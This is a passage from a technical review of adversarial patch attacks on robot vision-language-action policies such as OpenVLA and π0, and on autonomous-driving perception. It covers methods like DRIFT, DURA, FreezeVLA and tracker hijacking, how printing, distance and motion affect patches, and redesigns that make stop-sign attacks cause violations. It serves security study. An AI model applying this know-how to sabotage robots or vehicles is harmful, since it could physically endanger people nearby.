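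The complete method still clearly outperformed the older objectives. Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA to compute a patch covering 5% of the image, then tested it on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites. The patch reduced task success from 98% to 6%, while the best older objective reduced it to 41%. When the attacker had the victim's weights, UPA-RFAS reduced OpenVLA's success to 0.5%, about the same as the older attacks. Patch size strongly affected transfer. In the test with 61.5% success, a patch covering 3% of the image left success at almost 80%, and one covering 10% reduced it to 21%.

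### Why π0 looked robust

OpenVLA chooses its seven numbers one after another. π0 produces a whole action chunk at once by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in small steps:

$$A^{k+1} = A^{k} + \frac{1}{K}\, v(A^{k}, o)$$

$A^0$ is a chunk filled with noise, $o$ is the observation (images, instruction and joint readings), and $v$ is the velocity, the network's output for how to change every number in the chunk. After $K = 10$ steps, the arm can carry out the chunk.

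Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that the apparent robustness of policies of this kind was mostly an illusion, because earlier attacks had aimed at the final action or the image features and ignored the refinement steps in between. Under EDPA, π0 still completed more than half its tasks, and patches made for other models barely affected it. Tae and Lee also cite a benchmark in which π0 was much more robust to simple perturbations than models that choose their actions bin by bin.

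DRIFT, their attack, makes the velocity at the first step as different as possible from its normal value:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(A^0, o^{+}) - v(A^0, o) \big\rVert^2$$

where $o^{+}$ is the observation with the patch in it. Each later step starts from the result of the one before, so an early error carries through to the finished chunk. Tae and Lee checked this by letting the patch affect only one early step and using clean images for the others. The error shrank at first and then grew about threefold. In an actual attack the patch is present during all ten steps, because they share the same images. Only the objective is limited to the first.

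Attacking only the first step broke 99.8% of the tasks that π0 could otherwise complete, while attacking the first three or five steps broke only 78% and 80%. This happened because a change of colour that increases the error at the first step tends to decrease it at the last ones, so the steps' contributions partly cancel when the program adds them up. Tae and Lee repeated the three-step and five-step attacks with an algorithm that reduces such conflicts, and both reached 100%. With all ten steps, the same algorithm only raised the rate from 15% to 31%.

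Targeting any one of the first six steps worked almost perfectly, while targeting any one of the last four had almost no effect. Tae and Lee chose the first step mainly because it takes the least computation.

DRIFT places its patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. For π0, the patch covered 2% of the image. Task success was 95% without a patch, about 92% with a random patch and 0.2% with DRIFT. The successor model, π0.5, needed a patch covering 8% of the image, which cut success from 97% to below 1%, while a random patch of the same size only reduced it to 91%. The patch was made using images from the Spatial suite only, but it worked on all four suites.

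The main camera's view stayed clean throughout, but this did not protect either policy. A patch in the main view alone might do less harm, because only the wrist camera sees the grasp up close.

The older objectives did far less damage to π0, even with similar or larger patches. The largest-error objective made π0 fail 13% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and EDPA made it fail 25%. On π0.5, the largest-error objective caused 30% of these tasks to fail on average, but the results varied so widely across three random starts that one patch probably made nearly every task fail and the other two almost none. An attack that ignores the refinement steps can therefore succeed, but not reliably.

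The failures followed a pattern that Tae and Lee call a phantom grasp. In five recorded trials the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before the arm could have touched anything. In the clean trials it closed around step 46, at the object. After the phantom grasp, the arm kept moving but on average came no closer than 19 cm to its target. The tests don't show what the same patch would do if it first appeared after the arm had picked up the object.

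### Patches on the arm and patches that look like objects

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a sticker on the gripper stays in the same place in the camera's image. The sticker would move, turn and change size in a fixed camera's image as the arm worked.

*When Alignment Fails* introduces VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on a fine-tuned OpenVLA in LIBERO. One of its patches sits on the robot's arm or gripper, and another imitates a small object that might lie in the scene, such as a block or a tool. The attack uses the model's weights to optimise both patches so that the action differs as much as possible from the correct one. The formula for inserting the patches uses a fixed region of the image, which suits an object lying on a table but not a sticker on an arm that moves through a fixed camera's view.

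The paper reports failure rates above 60% across its categories of attack, and up to 100% in long tasks. These categories also include reworded instructions and image noise, and one rewording attack averaged only 40%. These overall figures therefore give little idea of how well a patch on the arm works.

Han and colleagues disguised the pattern further with a method called DURA. Most optimised patches look like coloured noise, which someone tidying a workspace might well remove. DURA uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. It adds noise to an ordinary picture and lets the generator restore it. After each step of the restoration, DURA nudges the picture towards one that makes the robot carry out the attacker's chosen action. It also keeps pulling the picture back towards the normal restoration to keep it looking fairly natural.

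If the program has the model's weights, it can calculate each small change to the picture directly. Otherwise, it tries many slightly different pictures and moves towards those for which the policy predicts actions closest to the chosen one.

When designed with access to the model's weights, the patch made every trial fail on both OpenVLA and π0-FAST. On π0-FAST, a version designed using only queries to the model also made every trial fail, compared with failure rates of 14.5% without a patch and 20.8% with an ordinary picture in its place. Unlike π0, which uses flow matching, π0-FAST generates its actions as tokens, as OpenVLA does, so these results don't show whether the patch works against flow-matching models.

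The query-based attack's success depends heavily on the number of queries. In a separate test on LIBERO, the failure rate rose from 49% with about 13,000 queries to 100% with about 200,000. OpenVLA's failure rate with an ordinary picture is not far below 49%, so the attack may have achieved little with 13,000 queries. An attacker would need a copy of the policy, or an interface whose owner doesn't notice so many requests.

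Han and colleagues used six automatic image measures to assess how natural the patches looked. By these measures, scenes with DURA's patches were closer to the patch-free scene than scenes with patches from the three older attacks they compared. The measures can't show whether a person working next to the robot would find a patch suspicious, which probably depends on what else is on the table.

### Why patches carry over poorly

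The following table lists task success for patches computed on one model and tested on another. Its UPA-RFAS patches come from simulated scenes, and its DRIFT patches are the larger size, which covers 8% of the wrist image.

| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | No patch | Random patch | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | OpenVLA fine-tuned for Long | OpenVLA fine-tuned for each other suite | 84% | 78% | 0% |
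| EDPA | OpenVLA before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites | 98% | not reported | 6% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97% | not reported | 44% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | not reported | 86% |
| EDPA | π0 before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned π0 | 85% | 81% | 76% |
| DRIFT | π0 | π0.5 | 97% | 91% | 89% |
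| DRIFT | π0.5 | π0 | 95% | not reported | 72% |

Patches transfer best between versions of OpenVLA. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only moderately, so a weakness in the original image encoder can remain in every version fine-tuned from it. This helps attackers because many robot developers start from the same few open models.

Patches lose most of their effect when transferred between OpenVLA and π0, which have different image encoders, training data and ways of producing actions. UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success rate by six points in this test. Random patches lowered it by about five in the EDPA test, so the optimised pattern may have had little more effect than an arbitrary one. Wang and colleagues (2024) saw a similar result when they tested their OpenVLA patches on LLaRA, a different VLA, in another benchmark. The best patch at each level of difficulty raised the failure rate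 by 6 to 15 percentage points, but they did not test a random patch for comparison.

A patch doesn't necessarily transfer between models that share a design, either. π0 and π0.5 both use flow matching, and DRIFT breaks each of them almost completely when it has that model's weights. But a patch computed on π0 left π0.5 at 89%, compared with 91% for random colours. Tae and Lee conclude that both models are vulnerable in the early steps, but that an attack needs a different pattern for each.

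Much of this gap comes from how the program finds the patch. It tracks how one particular set of weights responds to each small change of colour, and the usual objective doesn't reward a patch for working on any other set. UPA-RFAS tries to correct this by disturbing features that several models share. This helps among relatives of OpenVLA, which have many features in common, but much less elsewhere.

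When Han and colleagues tried UPA-RFAS on π0-FAST, 26% of trials failed, about five points more than with an ordinary picture. Their own attack, which could query π0-FAST, made every trial fail. Keeping an unfamiliar policy's weights secret therefore gives some protection against a patch made using another policy, but not against someone who can query the policy freely.

### Making the robot stop

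An attacker can also make a robot do nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that defined the three objectives above) made three VLAs stop acting in 76.2% of cases on average. The rate was 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0.

FreezeVLA digitally alters the entire image instead of adding a patch. It changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The attacker needs the model's weights and must alter the image data inside the machine. Random noise stopped OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never stopped the other two models.

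The attack freezes the robot by raising the probability that the model outputs a token meaning "do nothing" or a marker that ends the action sequence. The attacker doesn't know what instruction the robot will receive, so the program optimises the image against many. It takes 20 instructions, replaces words with synonyms to find the wordings that best resist the freeze, and adjusts the image until it works against those as well. Variety of instructions mattered most. An image optimised for a single instruction froze OpenVLA in only 17% of cases and π0 in 2.5%.

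The paper describes π0 as using a marker to end each chunk, but flow matching refines a chunk of fixed length and has no such marker. The researchers probably tested a version of π0 that outputs tokens, in which case the 59.8% result isn't evidence about flow-matching policies.

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze lasts longer than other errors. When an attack causes a wrong movement, the arm or the camera shifts, and a change to the image computed for the old view may no longer work. A frozen robot keeps the same view, so a change that succeeds once goes on working. People may also be slow to notice, since a motionless robot looks as if it is on standby or has finished its task.

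The argument is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it over time. They used single images from the LIBERO data and counted how many made the model output inaction. FreezeVLA reports no task success rates or complete runs. Han and colleagues list it at 95.4% on OpenVLA beside 100% for their own attack, which is misleading because the first figure is the share of images that caused inaction and the second is the share of tasks that failed.

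The same reasoning should apply to a patch, because a stopped arm can't move to a position where the patch is hidden or looks smaller. The bread-basket test is consistent with this, as the printed patch held the arm still until someone removed the patch. The view would still change if a person reached into the workspace or the light shifted, but a patch optimised over many scenes should tolerate that better than a perturbation computed for one image.

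## What changes when a patch is printed and the camera moves

The printer, the light in the room and the camera all alter a patch before it reaches the model. Some of these changes vary between images as the robot moves, so a patch that works perfectly in simulation may be much less effective on a real robot.

### From image file to camera pixels

| Step | What happens to the pattern | When the loss is largest |
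|---|---|---|
| Printer | Vivid colours become duller, printable ones | The pattern relies on saturated colours |
| Paper and light | Lamps tint the print, shadows darken it and glare hides parts of it | The paper is glossy and near a lamp |
| Perspective | The square turns into a narrower four-sided shape | The camera looks from the side |
| Distance and focus | Neighbouring details blend together | The print is small, far away or out of focus |
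| Motion blur | Details smear along the direction of movement | The camera moves fast in dim light |
| Exposure | The whole print gets lighter or darker | A window or lamp is in view |
| Sensor noise | Random grain covers the pattern | The light is dim |
| Camera software | Sharpening, contrast and compression change edges and colours | It depends on the camera |

Colour is fairly easy to plan for. A printer mixes a few inks on white paper, so it can't produce the most vivid colours a screen shows. Attackers usually penalise colours that are hard to print, as Zolfi and colleagues did for their film on the lens.

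Motion blur depends on how far the camera travels while its shutter is open. If a camera moves sideways past the print at half a metre per second and its shutter is open for a fiftieth of a second, it travels 1 cm in that time. Every point of the print smears over 1 cm, and details narrower than that in the direction of movement fade.

The usual objective averages over random views, but this helps only with the changes the attacker includes. Wang and colleagues (2024) varied only the patch's rotation and skew. Liu and colleagues varied rotation, brightness and contrast, and calculated the perspective from each camera's position. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated perspective changes and calibrated the colours for a test with a printed patch.

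A patch can also lose some of its effect after the camera captures it. Lu and colleagues point out that a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly make up for wrong actions from the policy.

### How much detail a 10 cm print keeps

The apparent size of a print follows from simple geometry. For a print of width $W$ that faces the camera from a distance $Z$, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}, \qquad f = \frac{N/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

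where $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's field of view. Take a camera with a square image 640 pixels wide and a field of view of 60°, which gives $f \approx 554$. Many policies shrink the image to 224 × 224 pixels before they process it, so the table includes that step.

| A 10 cm square print | At 0.5 m | At 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width in the camera's image | 111 pixels | 11 pixels |
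| Width after shrinking | 39 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Total pixels after shrinking | about 1,500 | about 15 |
| Share of the image | 3% | 0.03% |
| Part of the print that one pixel covers | 2.6 mm across | 2.6 cm across |

Lu and colleagues optimised patches of 50 × 50 pixels. If such a patch were printed 10 cm wide, each cell would measure 2 mm, and the finest details would already merge at half a metre. At 5 metres, each pixel of the shrunken image would average about 170 cells, leaving only a few blocks of colour. The print would have to be about 1.3 metres wide to fill 50 pixels of that image from the same distance.

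The same geometry gives a rough estimate of when a print becomes dangerous. Han and colleagues' pasted patches had a modest effect when they filled 1% of the image and a nearly total effect at 5%. For this camera, a 10 cm print fills 1% of the image at 87 cm and 5% at 39 cm. A camera approaching at 25 cm per second would move between those distances in about two seconds. The real thresholds would differ, because a pasted patch doesn't lose effectiveness through printing or movement.

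### Patches that fail when the arm moves

A patch may mislead the model in a still image but lose its effect as soon as the arm moves, a failure called "adversarial flickering". Ordinary optimisation can cause it by finding a pattern that works very well, but only with exactly the right colours. Camera noise or a small shift in the light can then be enough to make the patch fail.

One remedy is to judge each candidate patch by its performance after the most damaging small change. In the notation of the earlier objective, this becomes

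$$p^{\star} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L\big(f(A(p+\epsilon,\, x,\, t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small change to the patch's colours and $\rho$ limits its size. For each image and view, the program estimates which change would weaken the attack most, and then improves the patch with that change applied. Suppose one pattern scores 10 as computed but 2 after a small change, while another scores 8 and 7. The ordinary objective selects the first pattern and the new one selects the second.

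This protects against small errors, such as sensor grain or a slight shift in ink. To handle large distortions, the remedy also includes random changes of perspective and a penalty for abrupt colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Motion blur affects smooth patterns less because they have little fine detail.

There is little evidence of how much the worst-case step helps. UPA-RFAS, the method of Lu and colleagues, includes a related step. In their simulated transfer test on OpenVLA-OFT, task success was 62.25% without this step. With it, success was 62.75% when each colour value in the image (0 to 255) could change by at most 1, 58% with a limit of 4, and 61.5% with a limit of 16. These small differences could easily be due to chance.

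Mild blur alone may not weaken a patch much. When Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same slight blur to every image in a simulated test, the average failure rate was 80.2%, compared with 81.0% without blur. Blur from a moving camera, however, changes in strength and direction.

A flickering patch can still disrupt an important action chunk, but the robot may recover between disruptions. Wang and colleagues (2026) saw such recoveries in simulation, where an older patch designed to make the robot move in the wrong direction caused only brief deviations.

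### Why a distant patch is hard to simulate

Robot arms usually work within about a metre of the objects they handle, but drones and cars can have a pattern in view from much farther away. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could evade an object detector at different distances by holding a printed pattern measuring 72 × 50 cm. Earlier patterns had mostly stopped working at medium and long distances. Cheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way attackers had simulated distance, which was only to shrink the image file and paste it onto a small figure.

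A real pattern also changes colour with distance, because air scatters some of its light away and scatters light from the sky towards the camera:

$$I_d = I_0\, e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I_0$ is the pattern's colour close up, $S$ the colour of the sky, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ the strength of the scattering. The formula has the same form as the one for translucent dots on a lens, so haze also reduces the pattern's contrast.

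The camera then blurs the image before recording any pixels, because a filter spreads the light slightly and each sensor element averages the light that falls on it. A correct simulation blurs the patch before shrinking it, since shrinking alone can preserve fine details that a real camera would average away, or create false stripes. If a pattern 200 pixels high in the file appears 20 pixels high in the photograph, a blur one pixel wide in the photograph corresponds to ten pixels in the file. Finally, the camera's software adjusts sharpness, contrast and colour.

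Cheng and colleagues combined these effects in a program called the Distant Image Converter. It has only 15 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to photographs of 45 printed images at distances from 4 to 40 metres. On prints not used for fitting, the converter's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simply shrinking the image rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

This modest gain in realism had a large effect on the attack. The tests used printed patterns at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, with three people in three places. Against the detector YOLOv5, the average success rate was 22% for a pattern made without the converter and 65% for one made with it. A further step, which dealt with a conflict between short and long distances, raised the rate to 74%. A random pattern achieved 5%.

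Adding more random variation during optimisation did not have the same benefit. An older method achieved 22% with its usual variation in colour and noise, 10% with three times as much and 8% with ten times as much. A likely reason is that haze and camera blur change the pattern in predictable ways, while with random variation the pattern is optimised for many changes that never occur.

With the converter, simulated success rates were also close to physical ones. The new pattern succeeded 73% of the time in simulation and 74% in print, while the older one succeeded 28% of the time in simulation and 22% in print. The new pattern also worked on two other phone cameras, with success rates of 68% and 72%. Much of the gap between simulation and reality therefore came from a flaw in the simulation that attackers can correct.

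It is harder to remove the conflict between distances, where improving a pattern for one range can weaken it at another. Only the coarse shapes are visible from far away, while the fine texture is also visible close up, and different coarse shapes work best at each range. Cheng and colleagues shaped the coarse structure mainly for long distances and the fine texture for short ones.

The pattern's effect still varied with distance. In an additional test, the detector missed the person 39% of the time at 5 metres and 41% at 9 metres, but between 93% and 98% of the time from 15 to 28 metres. It missed everyone at 50 metres, but that can't be attributed to the pattern, since it also missed 98% of people who held no pattern. A machine approaching someone with this pattern would often detect the person at close range, but perhaps too late to stop.

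### How realistic the tests on robot arms are

Most results for patches on robot arms, including those for EDPA, DRIFT and VLA-Fool, come from simulations in which the patch was digitally pasted into the camera image. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues (2024), the pasted patch kept the same place, size and shape throughout each run, even as the arm moved.

The word "physical" can be misleading in two of these papers. In their "physical" settings, Wang and colleagues (2024) and Lu and colleagues computed patches from recordings of real robots but tested them in simulation, without a printer or a real camera. The results show how well a patch works in scenes that look different from those used to make it. OpenVLA-OFT completed 40% of tasks when Lu and colleagues computed their patch from real recordings, compared with 6% when they computed it from simulated scenes.

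Liu and colleagues tested a patch under more realistic conditions, though still in simulation. Their simulator drew a 25 cm square as part of the scene, so the patch changed shape with the camera's angle and disappeared behind the arm or an object. They optimised it on one policy and tested it on others. The patch reduced π0's task success from 93% to 24%, while a random patch reduced it to 76%. For OpenVLA-OFT, success fell from 96% to 49% with the optimised patch and to 88% with a random one. A patch can therefore still work when the perspective changes or something partly covers it, if the optimisation accounts for these conditions. Placing the patch under an object that the robot had to handle also contributed a lot to the effect.

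A test could go further by pasting the patch into a real robot's live video. This would include the real arm and scene, but leave out the printer, the paper and the camera's effect on the pattern. None of these studies clearly describes such a test. Wang and colleagues (2024) may have run one in their real-robot trial, but they don't make clear whether they printed the patch or added it to the webcam images.

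The strongest evidence comes from tests that put printed patterns in front of real cameras. Wang and colleagues (2026), Ye and colleagues, and *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper about a defence, all give success rates from such tests. Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues showed the effect on real arms but didn't measure a rate in this way. Liu and colleagues also disrupted a real robot with printed versions of their patches.

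### Results on real arms

| Trial | Number of trials | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2026), bottle into a pot | 50 per condition | 72% of tasks succeeded | 12% succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), toy between bowls | 50 per condition | 58% succeeded | 8% succeeded |
| *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, average of three tasks | 100 per condition | 72% succeeded | 23% succeeded |
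| Ye and colleagues, choice between two objects | 15 per condition | 15 of 15 picked up the right object | 8 of 15 picked up the attacker's object |
| Wang and colleagues (2024), several tasks | 100 in total | Only tasks that the robot could do | About 43% failed |
| Lu and colleagues, three tasks | Three runs of each | No rate given | All failed |

The trial by Wang and colleagues (2026) shows no sign that printing weakened the attack. The printed patch stopped about 83% of the bottle tasks and 86% of the toy tasks that the arm would otherwise have completed. In simulation, an average of 81% of all trials failed under the same kind of attack, including trials that would have failed without a patch. If the simulated models succeeded 76.5% of the time without a patch, as Wang and colleagues (2024) measured for the same family of models, the attack stopped about three quarters of the tasks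 they would otherwise have completed.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The print was 18 cm wide, and a rigid support kept it roughly facing a fixed camera above the workspace, which avoided most of the losses from perspective and all of the blur from camera movement. The researchers also didn't test a print with random colours, so an unfamiliar board in the workspace might have caused some of the failures by itself, especially as the arm was already unreliable.

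*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* used a different robot arm, and its printed patch made the robot fail about 68% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The researchers randomised the objects' starting positions and the order of the trials, so a favourable arrangement or a gradual change in the room is unlikely to explain the result. They also compared the patch only with a clean scene.

Ye and colleagues tried something harder, using a patch on the wall to make a real robot arm pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. The robot took the watch in 8 of 15 trials (53%). It always chose the bee when there was no patch, which is good evidence that the patch controlled its choice and didn't just disrupt it. In simulation, their patches redirected the same type of policy at a similar rate, in 48% to 51% of runs. But with only 15 trials on the real arm, the true rate there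 could be between about 30% and 75%.

The new method repeatedly runs the robot with the current patch and corrects the patch for the situations the robot actually reaches. It redirected the real robot in four more runs than an older method, which used only fixed recordings and succeeded in four of 15 runs. Simulated results for this policy also favoured the new method, but the difference in real runs is too small to confirm the advantage.

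Wang and colleagues (2024) found the largest gap, with a failure rate of 100% in simulation and about 43% on the real arm. Printing or camera losses may explain part of it, but the two tests also used different tasks and scenes. Even the 43% may overstate the patch's effect. The researchers included only tasks the robot had been able to do, but a robot that succeeds once can fail the next time without any attack. They give no failure rate for repeated runs without the patch.

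The nine failures reported by Lu and colleagues are notable because the team had no access to the victim model and put the patch in different places. But without a count of clean runs, we can't tell how many of the nine tasks the robot would have completed if there had been no patch.

These trials hardly test the effect of a moving camera. Both teams led by Wang used a fixed camera, so the arm's movement didn't blur the patch or change its size in the image. A camera on a robot's wrist or a drone would capture the same print from changing distances and angles, so the pattern could look different in every image.

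## Road vehicles: from a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

Many driving systems have a tracking stage between scene recognition and planning and control, partly to discard brief errors. A patch can therefore make a car's vision software misread a single video frame without changing how the car drives.

### How a single-frame error disappears

Multiple object tracking links the detector's boxes from successive frames into tracks. Each track records one object's position and velocity. A planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering, acceleration and braking.

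*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a tracker usually works. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts where each tracked object should appear in the next frame. The tracker matches this prediction to a detected box that overlaps it, then corrects its estimate of the object's position and velocity. It starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ frames in a row, and deletes a track only after $R$ frames without a match. The paper cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

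These two thresholds filter out brief false detections and brief misses. If the detector reports a false stop sign in one frame, the count never reaches six and no track begins. If it misses a real sign in one frame, the tracker keeps the sign at its predicted position. To erase the sign, a patch has to make the detector miss it 60 times in a row, because a single detection restarts the count. Even if the detector misses the sign in 59 of every 60 frames, or about 98%, the tracker keeps the track. Jia and colleagues therefore concluded that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98%, which no attack had reached at the time.

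That requirement depends heavily on $R$. If a patch hides the sign in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, it hides the sign in $R$ given frames in a row with probability $p^R$. For $p = 0.9$, this is about 0.2% when $R = 60$ but 53% when $R = 6$. Short thresholds are common in practice. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists an $R$ of 6 for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI, two widely used open driving systems. Misses also tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so long runs are more likely than under the independence assumption.

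Planning and control remove some of the remaining errors. A false object beside the road doesn't matter if the planned path doesn't cross it. The car's inertia also limits the effect of a brief error, since braking at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second lowers the speed by only about 2 km/h.

Lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, is vulnerable in a different way. One wrong estimate of the lane's position barely moves the car, but repeated errors in the same direction add up. A car heading 2° off course at 50 km/h drifts sideways about half a metre every second.

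### Early road tests and the missing traffic violations

The first attacks on traffic signs targeted perception alone. After Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign classifier with stickers, researchers moved on to detectors, at first with little success outdoors. Jia and colleagues report that one set of stickers worked only indoors at short range and that another pattern failed at several viewing angles. By 2019, one team had reached a 72% success rate with a car driving at a constant 30 km/h on real roads. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. By 2021, others were testing dirt-like road patterns against lane centring, the kind of attack that Gupta and Passerone describe.

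Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine (a team unrelated to the robot-arm studies) tested whether attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then made a simulated car's detector miss signs at the same rates. The simulated car also had a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (about 40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

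None of the five attacks caused a violation, although the most effective one had a success rate of 71% against the detector alone. In every run, the tracker was tracking the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could stop. At 30 mph, that point was about 15 metres from the stop line. One attack on the YOLOv3 detector reduced detection to 38% at 20 to 25 metres, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

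The 71% figure also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands for the older detector YOLOv2, which almost never found any stop sign beyond 20 metres. In the same data, the average miss rate for an unaltered sign works out at 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

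Wang and colleagues (2023) then made two changes to how they computed the patterns. A sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance. As a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. A width of 50 pixels is therefore four times as common as a width of 100 pixels, but earlier attackers had sampled all sizes equally often. The team corrected this and also limited the optimisation to distances between the last possible braking point and the farthest point at which the detector finds a normal sign. Each change alone raised the average violation rate to between 20% and 28%, and together they raised it to about 70%.

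| Detector | Speed | Violations with the older pattern | Violations with the redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Higher speeds favour the attacker because the car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. Gentler braking has the same effect. The braking distances in the main test imply a deceleration of about 6 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 35 mph in 20 metres. At 3.4 m/s², the same car has to start braking 36 metres before the line. At this lower deceleration, even the older pattern for YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker thresholds and 50% with Autoware's.

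The finding that older attacks never cause violations therefore applies only to hard braking. Even there it may understate the risk, because the simulation dropped detections at random in each frame, while real misses occur over consecutive frames. The finding also doesn't extend to pedestrians. In the same study, an older pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%.

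### Stickers on signs and cars on sale

Ningfei Wang, first author on the stop-sign study, also led a test of commercial cars, which the team presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. UC Irvine (2025) describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of traffic sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The researchers tried three representative attack designs, using stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns. Some were meant to hide a real stop or speed-limit sign, and others to make the car recognise a sign that wasn't there.

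Some of the vehicles tested failed to recognise real signs, and others recognised signs that didn't exist. But an attack that worked on one system often failed on others, and the overall success rates were much lower than the researchers had expected from tests on academic models. The study's main contribution is its breadth. UC Irvine presents it as the first demonstration that stickers on roadside signs can confuse such vehicles, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* had reported a similar effect on a commercial car six years earlier.

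One likely reason for the low success rates is a design common in commercial systems, which the researchers call spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even if it fails to detect it in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed in every frame from the moment the sign becomes readable, whereas a brief success is enough to make the system register a sign that isn't there.

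A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a car stores a sign after recognising it once, and has 20 independent chances to do so. A sticker that hides a real sign 95% of the time has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of keeping it out of memory. A sticker that creates a false sign only 5% of the time has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of getting it into memory. Real systems probably need more than one frame to store a sign, but the imbalance remains. Wang told UC Irvine that memorisation made it harder to hide a sign, but made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected."

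Memory also changes where a patch has to work. In the simulated system, a pattern could succeed by hiding the sign shortly before the braking point, because the tracker deleted the sign after enough misses. In a car that remembers signs, the same pattern would act too late if the car had already recognised the sign from farther away. The Irvine team devised new measures of success that account for memory, and the results contradicted some claims in earlier papers.

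Kaspersky reports in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* that researchers had to show a false image for about 125 milliseconds to fool a Mobileye system and 400 milliseconds to fool a Tesla. A car at 60 km/h travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and 7 metres in 400. The images imitated real objects and were not optimised patches, but the times suggest that a sign patch switched on briefly, for example by a laser or a sound, could be visible for long enough to work.

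### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's tolerance of missing detections. Jia and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019 and called it tracker hijacking. For one or a few frames, a patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the car's true box with a similar one slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker accepts it and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the patch stops working, the old track may have moved too far to match the real car. If so, it continues in the wrong direction for up to $R$ frames, while the tracker needs $H$ detections of the real car to start a new track.

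The attack can make a parked car seem to pull out in front of the victim, which may then brake hard (a move-in attack). It can also make the car ahead seem to leave the lane, and the victim may then drive into it (a move-out attack). With the recommended thresholds, the false track lasts 2 seconds, but the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds after normal detection resumes. At 50 km/h the victim covers less than 3 metres in that time, so a move-out attack seems to need a short gap between the cars or a longer disturbance.

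On 20 recorded driving clips, Jia and colleagues report that hijacking succeeded almost every time when it affected three frames in a row, while hiding the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, object that these 2019 tests set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of producing them with a patch. When they rebuilt the patch method, it succeeded in about 21% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones.

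In ControlLoc, the paper's own version of the attack, a program first searches the back of the target car for the place where a patch most influences the detector. It then optimises the patch in two alternating steps. While the detector still reports the true box or misses the false one, the program adjusts the boxes' confidence scores. Once only the false box remains, the program adjusts that box's position and shape. Earlier methods added both goals into one sum, and progress on one often undid progress on the other.

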